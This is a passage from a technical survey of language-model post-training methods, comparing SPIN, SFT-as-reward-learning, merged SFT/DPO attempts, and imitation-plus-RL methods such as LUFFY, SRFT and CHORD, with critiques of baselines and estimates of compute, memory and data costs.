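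SPIN's advantage over DPO is less clear, because its lead is largest on GSM8K, where the starting model scored unusually low. Hua and colleagues measured 40.94 on GSM8K for another UltraChat SFT version of Mistral 7B, which is above SPIN's final score. Part of SPIN's gain may therefore be recovery from a weak start, although the checkpoints and prompt formats differ. DPO after SPIN still raised the average score by 0.9 points and the TruthfulQA score by 5, so the model learned something from preference pairs that it had not learned from the demonstrations.

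In one sample, when asked how people in Southampton commute, the SFT model gives precise percentages that it probably made up. After one round of SPIN, the model says it has no current statistics and describes the transport network in general terms, as the demonstration does. But when asked about economic growth in Horsham, the model after three rounds says it lacks recent data and then quotes growth forecasts to one decimal place from a named consultancy report, although the demonstration gives no figures. The model seems to have learned to give the disclaimer more reliably than to avoid figures it can't support.

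SPIN's four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, including 6 hours spent generating answers. The last round took 10 hours and added 0.19 points. SPIN doesn't need preference data, but it still needs an initial SFT stage, so it merges the two kinds of training less fully than IFT does.

### Reading SFT as reward learning

SPIN applies a preference loss to demonstrations. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary SFT already learns an implicit reward of the kind DPO learns. In one sense this is true of any training method, because DPO's formula gives every model an implicit reward relative to its starting point. SFT raises the implicit reward of the demonstrations.

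Their stronger claim is that the SFT loss follows from a general imitation objective,

$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E) + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert who wrote the demonstrations and $D_f$ measures the distance between the model's behaviour and the expert's. The derivation rewrites $D_f$ as a search over reward functions and substitutes the known best model for each reward, as DPO does. It then takes total variation as the distance. The result is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, plus terms that Wang, Cheng and colleagues treat as constant.

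The last step uses a formula for total variation that holds only for rewards between −½ and ½, but it doesn't impose that limit, and SFT can easily push the implicit reward beyond it. Without the limit, the formula describes a different distance, which is zero if the model matches the expert exactly and infinite otherwise. An infinite penalty overrides any KL term. This supports the paper's practical point that nothing in the SFT loss keeps the model near the pretrained one, but it undermines the claim that SFT minimises total variation.

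They suggest compensating for the missing restraint with a lower learning rate in the SFT stage. The usual rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and they used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral 7B. They also tried SFT losses derived from two other distances, Pearson χ² and squared Hellinger, which keep a restraint. Every model then went through the same DPO stage on UltraFeedback:

| SFT stage before DPO | Llama-3-8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
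|---|---|---|
| Usual learning rate | 17.3 | 15.6 |
| Lower learning rate | 19.4 | 21.5 |
| Pearson χ² | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 19.6 | 23.6 |

(These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The first row comes from public checkpoints that another team trained.)

The Pearson loss is an example of such a restraint. Without its state-value terms, it maximises $z - z^2/4$, where $z$ is the log-ratio of the model's probability for the demonstration to the reference model's. The incentive to raise the demonstration's probability falls to zero at $z = 2$, when the demonstration is about 7.4 times more likely than under the reference model, and reverses beyond that. Models trained with ordinary SFT had slightly higher win rates before DPO than models trained with these two losses, but they were not the best starting point for DPO.

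These experiments don't confirm the theory, because a lower learning rate would also help if SFT were overfitting. When SimPO replaced DPO as the second stage for Mistral, the lower rate reduced the score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult chat prompts, from 22.6% to 14.9%. But changing one setting in the first stage raised the Mistral pipeline's win rate by 6 points, more than IFT gained over SFT. A merged method that beats an untuned pipeline by a few points may therefore be benefiting from the pipeline's poor settings.

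The first stage may also need much less data than usual. Wang, Cheng and colleagues ran DPO from checkpoints saved early in SFT and found that most of the improvement came within the first 150 steps. At their batch size of 128, that is about 19,000 examples, or a tenth of the UltraChat set.

Other researchers change how much each demonstration counts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of post-training methods, lists iw-SFT (Qin and Springenberg, 2025). iw-SFT multiplies the loss on each example by the ratio of the example's probability under a second distribution to its probability under the reference model. IFT instead varies the weight within a single answer.

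### Two failed attempts at a merger

Wang, Cheng and colleagues report that they tried two ways of combining SFT and DPO and both failed, although the combination should be easy if SFT and DPO each learn an implicit reward.

They first trained on UltraFeedback with the SFT loss plus a weighted DPO loss, and adjusted the weight during training according to how often the model ranked the two answers correctly. The results on chat tests were poor with every setting they tried, perhaps partly because of the adjustment rule. As printed, the rule halves the DPO weight when ranking accuracy is below the target and doubles it when accuracy is above, which would drive the weight towards zero or towards very large values. Unless this is a misprint, the experiment is weak evidence about merging.

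For the second attempt, they split the SFT and DPO data into four parts each and alternated between them. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent:

| Part | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | 8.11 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 11.94 |
| 3 | 4.83 | 13.30 |
| 4 | 5.13 | 5.02 |

Each block of SFT wiped out the gain from the DPO block before it, even though UltraChat and UltraFeedback are similar in style. This supports the view that SFT is the more destructive stage, but the learning rates may have contributed, since the SFT rates in the main experiments were 2 to 40 times the DPO rate. DPO recovered more each time until the last part, where it brought no improvement.

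Wang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two objectives conflict in this setting. However, the blocks were long, whereas ALRIGHT can switch losses at every step. They suspect that merging would work better when the demonstrations are close to optimal, as SFT assumes they are.

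## Merging imitation with reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Demonstrations can be closer to optimal in mathematics and programming than in chat, because a program can check the answers and a developer can discard worked solutions with wrong ones. The same check can also supply the reward in place of preference pairs. Pang and colleagues used checked answers to build pairs for DPO with an NLL term, but the methods in this section reward each answer directly. The sequential pipeline these methods merge is SFT on worked solutions, usually from a stronger model, followed by reinforcement learning.

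### Rewards from a checker

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, have the model mark its final result so that a program can extract it. The reward is 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise. Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value model. For each problem, the model writes a group of $N$ solutions, and the advantage of solution $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

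$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}.$$

Training then maximises, over all tokens of all solutions,

$$\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the correct ones become more likely.

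If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, reinforcement learning might take a model from solving 10% of problems to 80%, but can't raise that rate from zero. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will also learn nothing from it in 92% of groups, because all eight attempts will fail.

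### What expert solutions add and what they disturb

The main advantage of merging the two methods is that a worked solution provides a training signal even when the model never succeeds. Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with little mathematical training, on an easy and a hard set of problems. Plain reinforcement learning worked on the easy set, but rewards collapsed to zero on the hard set.

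Zhao (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguishes making useful behaviour reachable from improving behaviour the model can already reach. SFT can do either. Reinforcement learning from the model's own attempts mostly does the second, so a model that can't yet solve the problems needs something else first.

Expert solutions pose a difficulty because they are off-policy and often far from anything the model would write. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, compared with 659 for Qwen's own. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell during the first few epochs, rose above its starting level, and then fell again as the model overfitted.

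*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) gives one reason for the disruption. The SFT gradient for a demonstration $y^*$ equals a reinforcement learning gradient with an unusual reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

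Viewed as reinforcement learning, SFT rewards only an exact copy of the demonstration, and the reward is larger when the model is less likely to produce that copy. A single token with a probability of 0.01 gets a reward of 100, whereas a checker gives at most 1. SFT therefore changes the model most where it differs most from the expert.

Imitation can also narrow the model's exploration. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts. Researchers track this variety with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A model with almost no entropy writes nearly the same solution eight times, and it learns nothing from a group of identical solutions.

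### LUFFY: an expert solution in the group

LUFFY, the method of Yan and colleagues, replaces one of the model's eight solutions with an expert solution to the same problem. The expert solution's influence on training depends on its advantage, which is calculated over the mixed group. In practice, Yan and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, so a solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. If the model's seven attempts all fail, the mean is 1/8, so the expert solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each attempt has −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the expert solution's advantage drops to 0.125, the same as that of every other correct solution. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training.

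The expert's tokens also need their own version of the ratio $r_{i,t}$, with the expert's probability in the denominator. That probability is usually unavailable, and the two models may split text into tokens differently, so LUFFY sets the denominator to 1. The ratio is then the model's own probability $p$ for the expert's token. The gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so the tokens with the lowest probability under the model hardly affect training. Yan and colleagues found that training reinforced the parts of expert solutions that were already likely under the model, and that the model's entropy collapsed faster than under plain reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose rapidly at first, then levelled off and ended about equal to that of plain reinforcement learning.

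Their remedy, policy shaping, replaces $p$ with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+0.1},$$

which is steepest for small $p$ and so moves the emphasis to unlikely tokens. With shaping, accuracy kept improving. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reran LUFFY as a baseline, also tried 0.01 and 0.2 for the constant and settled on 0.1.

Yan and colleagues prove that the unshaped method's squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ steps. The proof requires clipping the ratios to a fixed range, and the bound includes a factor of $\sqrt{r_{\max}/r_{\min}}$, where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest allowed ratios. LUFFY doesn't clip the expert's ratios. If they ranged from 0.0001 to 1, that factor would be 100, so the theorem guarantees little about real runs.

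The main experiments start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained heavily on mathematics, and use about 45,000 problems with solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. The six maths tests use competition and university-level problems, and include AIME and AMC, two American school competitions. The other three tests cover science and general knowledge.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, average of six (%) | Other subjects, average of three (%) |
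|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning + SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Adding the two losses together gave the worst maths score of the five, below either kind of training alone. LUFFY beat the sequential pipeline by 1.9 points in maths and 13.0 in other subjects, though the second gap comes mostly from the pipeline's poor score. Plain reinforcement learning, with no expert solutions, was within half a point of LUFFY in those subjects. LUFFY also used 59% of the pipeline's GPU time, because models that had been through SFT wrote very long solutions during reinforcement learning.

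### SRFT: weights that follow the model's uncertainty

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, keep an explicit SFT loss and adjust its weight by the model's entropy $H$. Their loss has four terms. In simplified notation, for an expert solution $y^*$ and the model's own correct and incorrect solutions $y^+$ and $y^-$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SRFT}} = -a\log\pi_\theta(y^*) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}}(y^*) - b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\big],$$

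with $a = 0.5\,e^{-H}$ and $b = 0.1\,e^{H}$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}}$ is LUFFY's treatment of the expert solution, without the shaping. At an entropy of 0.2, $a$ is 0.41 and $b$ is 0.12. At an entropy of 1, they are 0.18 and 0.27. An uncertain model therefore imitates the expert less and reinforces its own correct solutions more. The first rule is meant to limit disruption from unfamiliar text, and the second to keep entropy from collapsing.

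LUFFY raises the weight on the expert when the model fails, while SRFT's SFT weight depends only on the model's uncertainty. SRFT therefore pushes a model strongly towards the expert when it is confidently wrong, but more weakly when it is wrong and unsure, although it may need the expert just as much.

On the same data and base model as LUFFY, SRFT averaged 59.5% on five maths tests, compared with 54.5% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In other subjects it scored 62.5% against 54.6%. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. SRFT's average is 59.1% in the abstract, the sequential pipeline's is 52.5% in an earlier table, and the untrained model's is 34.0% in one table and 23.5% in another, so the evaluation settings evidently changed.

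The ablation doesn't show that adapting the weights to entropy helps. Fu and colleagues replaced each weight in turn with a constant 1, which lowered the average to 55.1% for $a$ and 56.2% for $b$. But $a$ can never exceed 0.5, so a constant of 1 at least doubles the weight on imitation. For $b$, a constant of 1 is eight times the weight's value at an entropy of 0.2. A constant near each weight's usual value would have separated the benefit of adapting the weight from the benefit of making it smaller.

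The analysis of the separate stages is more informative. SFT changed token probabilities throughout a solution, while reinforcement learning changed only a few. The order of the stages also mattered. Reinforcement learning alone reached 49.4%, but applying SFT afterwards cut this to 37.4%, which agrees with the earlier evidence that SFT is the more destructive stage.

### CHORD: fading the imitation or filtering its tokens

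Zhang and colleagues treat SFT as a side objective within reinforcement learning. Their method, CHORD, minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the weight on imitation (μ in the paper). The sequential pipeline is the special case in which $\kappa$ is 1 for the first stage and 0 for the second. CHORD-μ replaces that jump with a slope, lowering $\kappa$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. The fade matters, because every constant value that Zhang and colleagues tried did worse. With 0.02 the result was close to plain reinforcement learning, and larger constants could fall below it. Fu and colleagues had found an unweighted sum of the two losses more efficient than the sequential pipeline, so the evidence on fixed weights is mixed, but Yan and colleagues' result also counts against them.

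With a fading $\kappa$, the model still copied the expert's long-winded style. The second version, CHORD-φ, keeps $\kappa$ at 0.1 and multiplies the SFT loss on each expert token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. This weight is close to zero when $p$ is near 1, where training would reduce entropy, and when $p$ is near 0, where training would disrupt the model.

CHORD-φ and LUFFY therefore take opposite views of unlikely tokens. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the raw score of an expert token, leaving out the advantage in LUFFY and the factor $\kappa$ in CHORD:

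| Model's probability for the expert's token | SFT | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

LUFFY's updates are largest for tokens with a probability of about 8%, and CHORD-φ's for those at about 33%. Yan and colleagues see low-probability tokens as reasoning steps that the model lacks, whereas Zhang and colleagues see many of them as noise from an unfamiliar style. Both could be right for their own models, since LUFFY's main experiments start from a base model and CHORD starts from instruction-tuned models with habits worth keeping.

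For maths, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 expert solutions and 20,000 other problems for reinforcement learning. For tool use, where the model must call the right function with the right arguments, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
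| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

Zhang and colleagues searched over learning rates and epochs for the sequential baseline and chose the SFT checkpoint that scored best on the test set, which favours the baseline. CHORD-φ still beats it in every column, but the AIME leads are about one point on tests of 30 problems each, and the table has no error bars. CHORD-μ gains slightly in maths but loses 8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In tool use, a version of the pipeline with only one epoch of SFT scored 77.2, so the best amount of SFT depends on the task. CHORD-φ's lead in tool use is 1.3 points.

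### Switching on failure and starting from hints

Other methods decide problem by problem whether to imitate. Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), has the simplest rule. It trains on the expert solution with SFT if all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, and uses GRPO otherwise. This applies imitation where reinforcement learning has no signal, but one lucky success in eight attempts turns imitation off for that problem. ReLIFT, another 2025 method, collects the problems that the model fails and alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT on solutions to those problems.

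An expert solution can also serve as a starting point. In *UFT: Unifying Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025) give the model part of a solution as a hint and let it explore from there. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half of the time, it succeeds from the beginning in about one attempt in a thousand. With the first eight steps in the prompt, it succeeds in one of four, so a group of eight attempts usually contains both successes and failures. The paper proves that unified training can avoid the exponential growth in attempts that long problems otherwise require. Its main comparison is with SFT and reinforcement learning separately, which is an easier test than a comparison with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Prefix-RFT also has the model continue from the opening of an expert solution, and *Reuse your FLOPs* applies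 the idea to hard problems.

### Whether the stages can be separated in theory

*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that each of these two training stages necessarily damages the other, and concludes that developers should treat them as a joint problem.

Their first theorem assumes that SFT has matched the demonstrations perfectly and that reinforcement learning then reaches its exact optimum under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The SFT loss rises by

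$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big],$$

where $y$ comes from the demonstrations. This quantity is never negative, since the SFT loss was already at its minimum. But a higher SFT loss is not always damage. Suppose half of the demonstrations are right, with a reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, reinforcement learning raises the share of right answers from 50% to 73%, and the SFT loss goes up by 0.12 because the model has stopped copying mistakes. If a checker has removed all the wrong solutions, every demonstration has the same reward and the formula gives zero. The theorem then predicts no conflict in the very setting that LUFFY and SRFT use.

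The second theorem covers SFT after reinforcement learning. It assumes that SFT changes the model by at least a minimum amount. Its proof also relies on every such change reducing reward, which doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. A model that writes proofs could shift probability from one correct proof to another without losing any reward.

The experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, it raised the SFT loss above the original model's. When reinforcement learning came first, SFT then lowered accuracy to about 67%, two points below the original model's. These results show that the stages interfere, as Fu and colleagues also found when reinforcement learning came first. Niu and colleagues did not train a merged model, and a merged loss also has to compromise when its two parts disagree.

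### Faulty baselines

The strongest challenge to these mergers comes from *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), which found two software bugs that had weakened the SFT models in many published comparisons.

The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs. When a batch is too big for memory, software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights once. From September 2024, DeepSpeed passed on only the first micro-batch's gradient and silently dropped the others if users had also moved the optimiser to the CPU to save memory. The second bug, in OpenRLHF and some other training frameworks, averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If one mini-batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much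 as each token in the second, when all should count equally.

Yan and colleagues had trained their SFT baseline with the affected software. LUFFY ran on a different framework, verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug lowered only the baseline's scores. Limozin and colleagues repeated the SFT run three times with each fix. The average score across five maths tests and MMLU-Pro rose from 48.3% to 49.1% with the loss fix, 53.4% with the optimiser fix and 54.0% with both. An independent SFT run in verl reached 53.8%.

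On the same six tests, Yan and colleagues' published SFT scores average 44.4%, so about 4 of the 9.6 points between their baseline and the repaired one must have causes other than the bugs. For SRFT, the problem was that Fu and colleagues had used a tenth of the usual SFT learning rate and twice the batch size. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3% with those settings and 53.8% with the ones from LUFFY.

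They then ran the whole sequential pipeline, with 500 steps of GRPO after the corrected SFT, on the same dataset:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six maths tests (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, five maths tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
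| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |

(The scores for merged methods come from their own papers, except LUFFY's Llama score, which is from a rerun. ReLIFT, also a rerun, scored 48.8, 56.2 and 15.6.)

On Qwen, the pipeline leads the best merger by 3.8 points in maths, but SRFT still leads in other subjects. On Llama, SFT alone beats every merger by at least 12 points. Llama already received about 60% of the possible reward when reinforcement learning began after SFT. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30%. Limozin and colleagues argue that a merged run has to teach the model to solve problems and refine its solutions at the same time, while most of the model's own attempts still receive no reward.

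The learning rates suggest a more specific cause. According to *Reuse your FLOPs*, LUFFY trains at $10^{-6}$, a normal rate for reinforcement learning. The corrected SFT stage used $5\times10^{-5}$, fifty times as high. LUFFY's shaping also reduces how much each demonstration changes the model, and LUFFY went through the expert solutions only about 1.4 times, compared with three times for the pipeline in Yan and colleagues' experiments. A little imitation may have been enough for Qwen because it had already seen so much mathematics, while Llama had much more to learn. Training a merged objective with a separate, higher learning rate for the demonstrations would test this explanation.

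The pipeline can also use less computation than expected from Yan and colleagues' GPU times. With only 50 steps of reinforcement learning at a higher learning rate, it scored 55.6% in maths and used about 55% of LUFFY's estimated computation.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and their LUFFY run scored 46.3% on Qwen, below the published 50.1%. They also couldn't confirm that ReLIFT and HPT had used the faulty software for their baselines. Three of the Llama scores come from papers that used a simpler prompt template. These problems seem too small to explain the 22-point gap on Llama, but they could matter for the 3.8-point gap on Qwen. All the training was on mathematics, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

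Limozin and colleagues did not retest CHORD, but they list it among the methods whose baselines may need checking. They also accept that a merged stage might still help after proper SFT, though none of the five papers reports that combination. CHORD comes closest, because its starting models were already instruction-tuned. With those models, the better version of CHORD beat a tuned pipeline by 4.1 points on AMC and about one point on each AIME.

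## What merging saves and costs

Besides better results, the usual argument for merging is that one training run takes less compute than two. The saving depends on the method, because most merged objectives require about as much compute per example as the stages they replace.

### Counting operations

For each token it reads, a model uses every weight about once, for one multiplication and one addition. The forward pass, which computes the answer's probability, therefore takes about $2PL$ operations for a model with $P$ parameters and an answer of $L$ tokens. The backward pass takes about $4PL$, because it computes gradients both for the weights and for the values that pass between layers, and each set takes as many operations as a forward pass. *SOPO* (2026), a paper on training models to detect hallucinations, also counts two operations per parameter and token for a forward pass. Its figure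 of six for the step it labels "backward" equals the total for the forward and backward passes here.

For one preference pair with two answers of equal length, the rule gives:

| | Forward, trained model | Forward, reference | Backward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answer | $2PL$ | none | $4PL$ | $6PL$ |
| DPO | $4PL$ | $4PL$ | $8PL$ | $16PL$ |
| ORPO | $4PL$ | none | $8PL$ | $12PL$ |
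| SFT, then DPO | $6PL$ | $4PL$ | $12PL$ | $22PL$ |

Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO because it has no reference model. But it needs as many backward passes, which make up two thirds of its computation, so it uses only a quarter less computation than DPO. Compared with running SFT and then DPO on the same pairs, ORPO saves about 45%, and more than half of that comes from skipping the separate SFT stage.

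For a 7-billion-parameter model and 500-token answers, $PL$ is 3.5 × 10¹². Training on one pair then takes 7.7 × 10¹³ operations with the pipeline and 4.2 × 10¹³ with ORPO. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, would take 3.2 hours for one pass over 60,000 pairs with the pipeline and 1.8 hours with ORPO.

Other merged objectives save less compute or none. DPO with an NLL term takes $16PL$ per pair, the same as DPO alone, because the NLL term reuses a probability that DPO already computes. It saves the $6PL$ per demonstration of SFT only if the developer drops the initial SFT stage. Mix and ALRIGHT use $6PL$ per demonstration and $16PL$ per pair, as the pipeline does. UFT and IFT use $8PL$ per demonstration, a third more than SFT, because UFT runs a reference model and IFT processes each answer twice.

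The count excludes prompts. Adding a 500-token prompt to each answer would double every total but leave the percentages unchanged. The count also excludes the part of attention's compute that grows with the square of the text's length, which is small at 500 tokens.

Differences in the number of epochs matter more. Hong and colleagues' Llama-2 baseline uses one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, which takes $54PL$ of compute per pair. A single epoch of ORPO takes 78% less. But the ten epochs they allowed ORPO in the OPT experiments would take $120PL$, more than twice as much as the baseline.

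The 45% saving also depends on both stages using the same data. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on 1.94 million examples for two epochs, then DPO on about 259,000 pairs for one epoch. If the answers are equally long, SFT accounts for 85% of the operations. Training with ORPO on the pairs alone would save 89% of the operations but lose the SFT demonstrations. Keeping the demonstrations and replacing DPO with ORPO would save less than 4%.

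### From operations to hours

Two common techniques change the count. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding most intermediate values and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds about $2PL$ for each answer the model trains on. TRL enables it by default, according to the library's Hugging Face documentation page, *DPO Trainer*. With a LoRA adapter, the fixed weights need no gradients, so the backward pass takes only about $2PL$ per answer.

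| Operations per pair, in units of $PL$ | SFT | DPO | ORPO | ORPO's saving over DPO | ORPO's saving over SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6 | 16 | 12 | 25% | 45% |
| Full fine-tuning, checkpointing | 8 | 20 | 16 | 20% | 43% |
| LoRA | 4 | 12 | 8 | 33% | 50% |
| LoRA, checkpointing | 6 | 16 | 12 | 25% | 45% |

Recent timings roughly match the last row. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) used LoRA, checkpointing and TRL on one H100, and estimated from observed runtimes that three epochs take 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 hours for DPO. That makes DPO 3.0 times as long as SFT, compared with 2.7 times in the count. If ORPO also followed the count, it would take about 24 hours, compared with about 44 for SFT and DPO together.

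That projection may be optimistic, because training time is not always proportional to the number of operations. SOPO took 19% more operations than GRPO but only 11% more GPU-hours, and it finished 11.5% sooner because it ran on 20 GPUs instead of 16. Mix, unlike ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, was much slower than the sequential runs, although it does the same work per example. One 2026 comparison found that ORPO was the slowest method per epoch.

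### Memory

In full fine-tuning with the common Adam optimiser, each parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 112 GB. A frozen reference model needs only its weights, which take 14 GB at 2 bytes each. Removing it cuts the total from 126 GB to 112 GB, or 11%.

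The intermediate values take additional memory. ORPO saves none of that memory relative to DPO, since both train on two answers per prompt. Replacing PPO with DPO had already saved more memory than ORPO does. If the four models that Wang and colleagues count for PPO all had 7 billion parameters, they would need about 252 GB, because PPO trains the value model as well as the language model.

A developer can also remove the reference model without changing the loss. The reference never changes in standard DPO, so its log-probability for each answer stays the same. A program can compute these numbers once, store them and unload the model. For 60,000 pairs they take up less than half a megabyte. TRL has an option for this, `precompute_ref_log_probs`, which is off by default. Hugging Face notes that the option doesn't work with streamed datasets, with the memory-saving Liger kernel or with a reference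 model that updates during training.

Caching saves no computation in a single epoch, because the reference model still has to process every answer once. Over three epochs, it reduces DPO's computation from $48PL$ to $40PL$ per pair, compared with $36PL$ for ORPO.

With LoRA, the same weights can serve as the reference model, because switching off the adapter restores the starting model. A separate reference model would take a much larger share of the total memory than in full fine-tuning. The fixed weights take 14 GB, and an adapter with 84 million parameters, the size Bhandari and colleagues used for an 8-billion-parameter model, adds about 1.3 GB. A second model would nearly double that total.

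An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes loading two copies of the model as workable but very inefficient. For models that went through SFT with LoRA, it also lists the option of merging the SFT adapter into the fixed weights and then adding a new adapter for DPO. If the user supplies no reference model, the trainer switches off the new adapter to compute the reference probabilities. Without the merge, switching off the only adapter would leave the pretrained model instead of the SFT model.

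A small memory saving can still matter when a model barely fits on a GPU. Mahadik and colleagues kept a full copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each GPU for SFT, but for DPO on their main dataset they split its weights across GPUs, which adds communication. These DPO runs averaged 99 GPU-hours, almost as many as the 105 for the 8-billion-parameter model. On UltraFeedback, with shorter sequences and a full copy of the smaller model on each GPU, the smaller model averaged 8 GPU-hours and the larger one 19. Splitting the weights probably removed most of the smaller model's speed advantage. Removing an 8 GB reference model might sometimes avoid the split, but caching its outputs would free the same memory.

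### The price of data

For small models, data can cost far more than computation. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 10,000 school maths examples in about an hour, on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour. They put the computing cost at $0.00001 per example, but their figures give about $0.00018. The table compares the computing cost with the cost of the data. The prices for human data come from earlier work that they cite.

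| 10,000 examples | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Training with LoRA | 1.75 |
| Preference labels from GPT-4o | 11 |
| Demonstrations from GPT-4o | 23 |
| Human preference labels | 6,700 |
| Human demonstrations | 5,000 to 10,000 |

At this price, replacing SFT and DPO with ORPO would save about 3 dollars of computation, or the cost of four or five human labels. Computation makes up a larger share of the total cost for larger models, for full fine-tuning and for developers who reuse public datasets.

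Neither ORPO nor the pipeline needs separate demonstrations, since the pipeline can run SFT on the chosen answers. How a developer divides the data between the stages may matter more. Raghavendra and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments with up to 20,000 examples each. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT worked as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, spending most of the money on preference data after some initial SFT usually worked better, unless demonstrations were much cheaper than preference labels.

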